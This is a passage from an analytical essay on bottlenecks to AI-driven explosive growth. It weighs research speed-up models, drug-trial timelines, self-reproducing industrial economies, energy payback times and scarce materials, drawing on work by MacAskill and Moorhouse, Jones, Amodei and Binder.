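These are log rates, which compound continuously. A quantity growing at a log rate of 100 percent multiplies by 2.7 in a year, and one shrinking at 50 percent loses 39 percent.

At σ = 0.3 and the historical shrinkage of 1.7 percent a year, the second term is 2.4 percent, close to actual US growth. For growth to reach McCluskey's 30 percent, human tasks would have to shrink by about 18 percent a year, ten times the historical rate and four times the rate in computer manufacturing. The required rate would be 21 percent if σ were 0.2, and still 13 percent if σ were 0.5.

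The successive versions of the simulation also suggest that the elasticity, σ, affects income less than the pace of machines does. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3, along with some other revisions, reduced forecast income in 2060 from 19 to 13 percent above trend. Giving all machines the pace of computer manufacturing more than triples income by 2040. McCluskey is therefore right to concentrate on when automation will happen, even though he attributes the slow forecast to the elasticity.

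He adds that the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour no longer limits output. It would still matter for whatever became the new limit, and he expects energy to be one such limit. If energy, land and materials accounted for 10 percent of output and their supply stayed fixed, making everything else free would raise output tenfold at σ = 0.5 but only 2.7 times at σ = 0.3.

### How fast the remaining tasks must shrink

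Bottlenecks can hold back research just as they can hold back production. Davidson and colleagues found that growth in the network model can still explode if automation advances fast enough, and we can use the same arithmetic to calculate how fast it must advance.

Suppose AI labour grows by 100 percent a year relative to human labour, and σ is 0.5. If no more tasks were automated, extra AI labour would soon add almost nothing to output, because human labour would be the bottleneck. To prevent this, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall at (1 − σ) times the relative growth rate of AI labour, or about 50 percent a year (both percentages are log rates). So each time AI labour grows a hundredfold relative to human labour, the ratio must fall to a tenth of its previous level.

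If AI starts out doing half of all research tasks, people can still be doing only about 8 percent of them after five years and less than 1 percent after ten. A lower elasticity makes the condition stricter. At σ = 0.3, the ratio has to fall by 70 percent a year.

Nothing in the historical record comes close to this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the ratio fell by about 3 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. Tadepalli, however, estimated that AI becomes able to do 60 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling of task length. If that held for all research, a doubling every 22 months would be fast enough. But his estimate draws on tasks with a clear measure of success, and it concerns what AI can do, which can be well ahead of what laboratories let it do.

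Missing the target slows progress but does not stop it. If the ratio falls by only 25 percent a year at σ = 0.5, human labor increasingly limits research, but growth in total research effort still approaches 50 percent a year instead of 100. That would be enough for very rapid progress in many fields, even if it were too slow for an explosion.

If there is a task that machines can never do, the condition eventually fails, because the ratio cannot fall below some minimum. Suppose people must always do 3 percent of research tasks. If AI starts with half of the tasks and the ratio falls by 50 percent a year, the ratio reaches its minimum after seven years. Research effort then approaches a ceiling, and growth slows as new ideas become harder to find.

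The ceiling may be very high, however. At σ = 0.5, it is about 1,100 times what the same people could achieve without AI, and at σ = 0.3 about 150 times. These figures assume that every researcher can move to the remaining 3 percent of tasks and be just as useful there. That might be reasonable if the remaining work is choosing which questions to study, but a thousand more researchers would not shorten the wait for the result of a two-year experiment.

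## How far thinking can replace experiments and testing

Premise 2 is that skilled thinking is the scarce input at every link in the chain. A two-year experiment counts against this, unless a better thinker could skip the experiment, run a shorter one or find the answer in existing data.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that once AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers, AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years.

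They first estimate how fast AI research effort would grow after that. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability currently falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these give 25-fold growth a year. Their cautious scenario assumes only fivefold growth a year, which compounds to about ten-million-fold over the decade.

They then allow for diminishing returns with a standard formula:

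growth rate of technology = constant × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The first exponent means that a hundred times more research effort makes progress only about 30 times faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The second exponent means that once technology is twice as good, the same effort improves it at about a fifth of the speed.

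Under this formula, making progress ten times faster takes 21.5 times the research effort. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow by 40 percent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Research effort therefore has to reach about 620 times its starting level. Research effort in the cautious scenario easily exceeds this level and would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

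Research also needs laboratories and people to run experiments. When MacAskill and Moorhouse give these physical inputs a weight of 30 percent and hold them fixed, the required growth in thinking rises to about 7,000-fold. They allow for a requirement of 10,000-fold, and the growth in their cautious scenario is still a thousand times larger.

But this version of the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking would make progress only about 2.5 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers eventually spend most of their time waiting for experiments that must happen one after another. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress 13 times faster, before accounting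 for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under that assumption.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate therefore depends on AI finding ways around the shortage of experiments. They expect AI to reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and analysing the results. People could move from desk research to laboratory work, and robots could later take over. This all seems plausible, but they do not estimate how many experiments it would save.

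### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly argued against what he called "thinkism", the belief that thinking about a problem is enough to solve it. He was replying to an early version of Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI gets from protein folding to nanotechnology within days.

Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run very fast, but someone still has to check them against real cells, which grow at their own speed.

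MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in some ways AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures have saved millions of researcher-years. Those predictions could replace new experiments because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Nobody has comparable data on how people with a particular disease respond to drugs that do not exist yet.

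Kelly's argument is strongest against the claim that discoveries would arrive within days. He accepts that AI would speed up science, and his essay does not rule out a tenfold speed-up.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who found Davidson's 30 percent growth figure implausible, has tried to calculate the speed-up. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) treats research as a set of many necessary tasks, just as the weak-links models treat production. A laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money saved on one task to the others.

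At an elasticity of 0.5, roughly his figure for a typical field, progress would become 1 ÷ *r*² times faster if AI made everything free except a share *r* of today's research spending. He assumes that machines and other equipment account for one third of spending and people for the rest. If AI made all the equipment free, two thirds of the spending would remain, so progress would be 2.25 times faster.

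Those machines include microscopes and particle accelerators, which a smarter AI does not automatically improve. The last column of the table assumes that half the spending on machines stays as it is.

| Human research tasks that AI makes free | Speed-up if all machines are perfected | Speed-up if only half are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
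| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | Unlimited | 36 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take on slightly more than half of human research tasks in the first case and nearly four fifths in the second. In mathematics or software design, AI might do that without lab equipment. Benjamin Jones expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up more of the work.

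The elasticity comes from a study of how research output depends on the people in a team, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also argues from his own experience that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

The model measures progress per dollar, which can differ from how soon a particular technology arrives. Money saved on design can pay for ten trials at once, but it cannot make a two-year trial finish in two months. A large speed-up in the table could therefore mean that many more technologies arrive, but that each still takes years.

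Jones also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how progress in different fields adds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse count fast progress in some fields as making up for slow progress in others, whereas Jones expects the slow fields to hold back the whole economy through cost disease, much as someone cured of cancer may still die of heart disease. Both views can be right, because a century's worth of inventions might arrive in a decade without raising output or life expectancy as much as a century of progress would.

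Jones has since helped apply this kind of reasoning to real research as a lead author on Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), in the scenarios for statistics and computer science, research output roughly doubles with present AI and would rise at most 15 or 16 times if AI took over every step that is not physical. These scenarios are not forecasts, but they suggest that even computer-based fields contain enough physical work to limit the gains.

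### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biology researcher, rejects both extremes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five factors that could limit those returns.

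- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
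- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed for a computation.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might, for example, develop tests on cells that replace slower tests on animals. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

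His main argument is that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that many could have come sooner. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to see its potential.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems that thinking can replace experiments. Researchers found this repeating DNA in bacteria in 1987, but experiments didn't show that it helps bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Better thinking might have suggested those experiments much earlier, but somebody would still have had to do them. Discoveries that came late are also easy to notice in hindsight, so a list of them probably exaggerates how often better thinking was all that was needed.

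Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the essay asks how he can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. He can't be, but the possibility of an unknown shortcut only makes the delay uncertain, and doesn't justify assuming that it will disappear.

### Drug development

Drug development is a good test because companies have recorded how long each stage takes. The first row of the table is based on *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010), and the others are based on the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates* (2021), which covers 2011 to 2020.

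| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Design, then tests on cells and animals | 5.5 years | 35% |
| Phase 1: safety and dose in a small group of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: larger trials to confirm the result | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

Developing a new drug takes about 16 years, and only 8 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 trials reach the market. Even if AI made the first stage of development instant, a new drug would still take more than ten years.

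Choosing better drugs would help more than designing them faster. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase 2, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of Phase 1 trials. Each drug would take as long as before, but patients might not have to wait through so many failures.

Some of the remaining time depends on biology. Large trials of Alzheimer's drugs often treat patients for 18 months, because the disease progresses too slowly to show a clear difference much sooner. Two such trials in a row take three years, however clever the designers are. Companies could avoid some rounds of failed trials by testing many drugs at once. With 50 drugs that each have an 8 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 98 percent. But that assumes the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. If they all rest on the same wrong theory of the disease, they will all fail.

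Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work. If half of patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises this to 55 percent, but only about 20 in each group if the drug raises it to 90 percent. More effective drugs could therefore make trials much smaller, but researchers would still need to look for rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand, they have to treat about 3,000 people.

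Covid vaccines show how fast the process can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in two days in January 2020, began testing it on people in March and received emergency authorisation in December. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months instead of nine. But the American regulator, the FDA, wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants, so his timetable would have meant accepting less evidence. Other delays had nothing to do with biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key FDA meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

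Routine approval is a smaller part of the total time. The FDA aims to review most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for those with priority. Instant approval would cut 1.3 years from the 16, although simpler rules for running trials could save more time. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes AI speeding up early laboratory work, but says that policy and operations cause many of the later delays. AI may help with some of these too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using it to search medical records for suitable patients, since recruitment often holds up trials.

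### AI-designed drugs in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. If these drugs passed Phase 2 at the ordinary rate of 29 percent, at least four out of ten would still pass about a third of the time. AI therefore seems to produce molecules that are safe enough to continue testing, but it is still unclear whether they are more likely to work.

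One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule, and reached the first human trial in about two and a half years. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air by the end, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results are encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

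Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics found it using physics simulations and machine learning from the software company Schrödinger. Takeda, which now owns it, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. People disagree about whether to count it as an AI-designed drug, because its discovery relied so heavily on physics simulations.

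In September 2026, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI had sped up drug discovery far less than it had sped up mathematics. That is true, but it is too early to conclude much, because at the usual pace a drug that entered Phase 1 in 2021 would reach the market in about 2031.

### A growing backlog

Scientists already report that the bottleneck is moving from thinking to testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. While 41 percent reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, 25 percent reported that it had shrunk.

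Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time it saves. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work. The survey recruited scientists from online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI.

A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow without its research slowing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI raises the number it thinks of from 12 to 40. Its backlog then grows by 30 a year instead of 2. If it chooses which ideas to test at random, it will learn no faster, but if AI can pick out the ten best, it will make more discoveries with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing by how plausible an idea is, how much it would cost to test and how much uncertainty the result would remove.

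Automated laboratories could shorten the queue of experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can still do only limited kinds, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

Even in work that needs no laboratory, the bottleneck can move from one step to another. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had therefore been through the whole process. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw, change the code and check that the change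 breaks nothing else. AI could also do much of that work, so this backlog may shrink faster than a queue of mouse experiments.

### Estimating one technology at a time

All these estimates cover research in general or a whole field. Denain and Ho suggest that forecasters take one technology at a time and start by defining it precisely, for example as a probe that can reach another star and build copies of itself there. The assumptions about AI should also cover how fast it thinks and what machines it controls.

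Their proposal would extend exploratory engineering, which means using known science to work out whether and how people could build a future technology. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for spaceflight in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. His equation gives the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full weight ÷ empty weight)

Tsiolkovsky could rule out gunpowder as a fuel for reaching orbit by calculation, without building anything. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses from air and gravity. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh more than eight times as much full as empty. Gunpowder produces exhaust at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much full as empty.

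Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead when he proposed three satellites to relay radio signals around the world. He was right about the orbits, but he expected crews to live on board. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg later combined a 1980s probe design with a plan for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could start a project to colonise all the galaxies it can reach, but nobody has tested that conclusion.

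Denain and Ho admit that they chose examples that support their case, and that a record including all the failed attempts might look much worse. The two successes also show only that thinking can establish what is possible. Tsiolkovsky could not have used his equation to predict that the first rocket would reach space in 1944, because the date depended on decades of tests, explosions and military spending. Denain and Ho say that finding a plausible route is easier than predicting a date, but their own proposal includes estimating the time as well.

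Drugs may be a better place to start than interstellar probes. For an Alzheimer's drug, a forecaster could take the recorded length of each development stage, assume that AI makes design instant, and vary the number of trials that must run in sequence. With one 18-month trial to find a drug that works and another to confirm it, the minimum is three years plus the time to recruit patients and get approval. Each failure that sends the designers back to the start adds at least another 18 months.

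## Materials and energy

Once a drug or a battery has passed its tests, making it in quantity takes metals, fuel and factories. Premise 4 is that these inputs are plentiful or that their supply can expand quickly. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu describe explosive growth as plausible but list physical bottlenecks in production among the main open questions. One way to study these bottlenecks is to ask how fast factories could build more factories if machines did all the work and nothing else improved.

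### An economy of steel and machines

A simple model economy has only two goods, steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel or turn 5 tonnes of steel into one new machine. Labour is free, nothing wears out, and the economy starts with 90 machines.

1. Thirty machines make 300 tonnes of steel.
2. The other 60 machines use that steel to make 60 new machines.
3. The economy now has 150 machines, which is 67 percent more than before.

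Any other split gives slower growth. If only 20 machines make steel, there is enough steel for 40 new machines. If 40 make steel, only 50 are left to make machines. So 67 percent a year is this economy's maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate, which is also called the von Neumann growth rate. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, it would fall to 57 percent.

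If the ore gets worse and each machine can make only 5 tonnes of steel a year, the best split is 45 machines for each job, and growth falls to 50 percent. Each tonne of steel then takes twice as much machinery as before, but growth falls by only a quarter because most of the machines were not making steel. Even if making steel took no machines, growth could not exceed 100 percent, because a machine takes a year to make another one.

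Real economies have far more than two goods. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

With these tables, one can look for the highest growth rate *g* at which the following holds for every good at once:

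output = amount used up by other industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

In the example, all 300 tonnes of steel are used up, and the 60 new machines equal *g* × 90, so *g* is 0.67.

### A doubling every year

In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables for 2017 that cover about 400 industries. He assumes that robots and AI replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods. His growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 a year means output multiplies by 2.2 in a year.

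| How hard factories run | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during present shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year without stopping | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

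The cost of the robots makes little difference. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy he considers, making robots accounts for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent. Machinery accounts for 17 percent, up from 1 percent today, and construction for nearly 20 percent.

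In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder explains why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people can, would make the economy grow so much faster than it does now. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be available to staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting much more would be profitable. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

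Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, Binder finds rates of 0.39 a year for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France, so American methods are not unusually favourable.

Present methods are also poorly suited to an economy without workers. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that only people need, and lets industries choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner or return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if labour were nearly free. These changes raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Seventy years of progress in saving labour have more than halved the rate at which American industry could copy itself.

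All of this depends on automating physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since mechanical hardware has been good enough for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. If so, a breakthrough in AI reasoning is more likely to bring physical automation too, but this does not show how soon companies could train robots to work reliably on a building site.

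Binder thinks a few jobs that only people can do would not limit production much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that task. This assumes that they would all be good at it.

Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair. A maximum growth rate is most useful as evidence against the claim that materials and machinery would limit a fully automated economy to growth of a few percent a year, and Binder's figures make that claim hard to defend.

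### Poorer ores and less oil

Rapid growth would use up the best deposits first. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining about that much again. The average ore contained 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Each time that share halves, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock for every tonne of copper.

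Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne would require as the economy grew, assuming no better technology and no switching to other metals.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Dysprosium and iridium | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

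If copper and nickel mines needed two to three times as much equipment and iron mines 1.5 times as much, the growth rate would fall only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. It would fall for the same reason as in the steel example, but by less because mining is a small part of the economy.

But these estimates may not hold for long. An economy that doubles every year is ten times larger after little more than three years. By then, copper ore would be down to about 0.15 percent copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would have to be thicker, so scarce copper would probably change which materials are used rather than halt growth.

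Some rarer metals are harder to replace. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, and one type of equipment for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms of it per gigawatt, though another type needs none. Dysprosium helps magnets keep their strength in hot motors, and the alternatives perform much worse. One reader of Binder's work calculated that extracting the present supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics makers need some gold, so they would have to use less of it or recycle more instead.

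Oil is a much tighter limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's factories, roads and other capital took about 500 billion. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three more sets, which would use up the remaining oil. This estimate leaves out transport and heating. When Binder includes them in an appendix, oil runs short after the economy has about doubled. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

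The alternative is to run almost everything on electricity from other sources. Power plants that burn no fuel need more equipment for each unit of electricity, which slows growth.

| Energy supply, with factories running round the clock | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with five times the equipment for oil and gas | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
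| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Another reader objected that four hours of batteries are far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Solar power with no batteries would allow growth of 0.68 a year, so even four hours of storage slows growth considerably. Storing enough for a whole night would probably slow it further, unless batteries became much cheaper to build than he assumes.

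### Energy payback time

Energy also sets a speed limit of its own. If building a solar panel takes 100 units of energy and the panel produces 10 units a day, it needs ten days to repay the energy that went into it. This is its energy payback time. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than a tenth a day, even if everything else is free, because the panels cannot supply the energy to build their replacements and additions any faster:

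maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

Binder estimates that a solar-powered electricity industry using present technology has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting the electricity used throughout its supply chain. This limits its growth rate to 0.64 a year. In a version of his model that runs on fossil fuels, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

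Binder has also worked out how short the payback time could become after decades of engineering. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. An economy that doubles every few weeks has little need for panels that last that long. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that would last a year. Workers or robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals that work well in the laboratory but that manufacturers do not yet use on a large scale. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night.

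If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres, the whole system takes about 10 days to produce as much energy as was used to build it. At 3,000 kilometres it takes about 28 days, because the cables and towers need so much metal.

The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build, which matters more when growth is fast. In Binder's design, an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy to build as it uses in 16 days of production. Over a working life of one year, this adds about 4 percent to the energy needed to make the metal. But if the economy grows by 5 percent a day, the average cell is only 20 days old, and building the cells adds about 80 percent.

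The shortest possible doubling time for the 1,000-kilometre system is about 16 days, including the factories and the time to build them. Other versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, the rarest ingredients, would run out early, at around 100 terawatts, which is five or six times the world's present power use. However, seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs might avoid caesium.

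Nobody has built this system, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Even if the real payback time were ten times longer, though, energy alone would allow a doubling in less than half a year. Binder thinks that complex products such as robots and chips may be a tighter limit, and says their long supply chains make them harder to analyse from basic physics.

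### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time by simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect rapid industrial growth to come in three stages, and to start later and proceed more slowly than the acceleration in AI research. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost immediately, but making millions of robots takes years.

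In the first stage, people do the physical work under AI direction. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them on each task. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run companies would triple output, and that a shift from office work to manual work would double it again. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase in physical output.

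This looks too high. Much of a factory's output depends on its machines, and Binder's rates suggest that existing equipment could produce only a little over twice as much even if it never stopped. His figures for management also imply a smaller gain. A plant that does better than 90 percent of its competitors gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

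Robots replace the workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

- American factories produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Better control by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. It also needs new factories to make more robots, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years, but cheap AI labour would bring it back down to about one.

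They say "a few years" instead at one point in their appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. They credit Binder with suggesting the first method, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

Growth should then speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, production has to double between one and five times before costs halve. If the first robot doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every third doubling, nine doublings take a little over five years instead of nine. Davidson and Hadshar warn that one type of equipment that gets cheaper more slowly than the rest could limit overall growth.

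The third stage relies on nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar think populations of tiny machines might double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips.

### What broad industries can hide

The most serious objection to Binder's calculation comes from a critic who thinks that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, which depends on many specialised suppliers.

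Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delivery times by investing more. The critic answered that it is unclear whether any amount of money can expand such a complicated industry that fast, and that the problem might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

An input can be hard to expand even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Suppose every robot needs a chip that makes up 1 percent of its cost and has no substitute, and chip production can grow by only 20 percent a year. Robot production would soon grow by only 20 percent a year too. An input-output table would not show this limit, because it is based on the assumption that doubling equipment and materials always doubles output.

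More detailed tables would not necessarily help. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 71 industries instead of about 400, and the round-the-clock growth rate comes out slightly lower, at 0.71 instead of 0.79, so broad categories do not seem to exaggerate growth in general. But the equipment figures cover only about 70 broad industries in either case, so the calculation treats a chip plant as if it needed the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics maker, although chip plants are exceptionally expensive.

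Binder said he had not studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. He also asked whether the problem is limited to the most advanced chips, since older kinds are probably much easier to make in bulk. If robots could run on those, or if AI came to need less computing power, a shortage of the best chips would matter less. His estimate with tenfold costs allows for each robot needing much more computing, but not for that computing being unavailable at any price.

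### Present shortages

Some of these inputs are already scarce. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook reported that data-centre growth was running into grid-connection delays and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that assembles finished chips into working units. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months.

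A long waiting list is a poor measure of how fast an industry can grow. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year, each of which takes three months to build, and has 300 orders waiting. A new customer has to wait about three years, but if the factory doubled its capacity, the wait would fall by half. Binder therefore bases his estimates on production time and ignores backlogs. In the long run, growth depends on how quickly someone can build another transformer factory, and whether they expect enough future orders to make it worthwhile.

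The rapid growth in computing power also does not show that all industries could grow as fast. Part of it comes from better chips rather than more of them. AI companies can also outbid other buyers for electricity, memory and construction workers, but only while they use a small part of the total supply. If every industry tried to double at once, they could not all get what they needed by outbidding each other, and growth would depend on how fast suppliers could expand. In Binder's model of that expansion, electricity is the slowest of the essential industries and takes about four years to double the first time.

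## Capital and the time it takes to build

An economy able to double every year could not start doing so immediately. Rich countries mostly produce consumer goods and services today, and they make too few of the machines that build other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder estimates how long it would take to change this.

### Starting small

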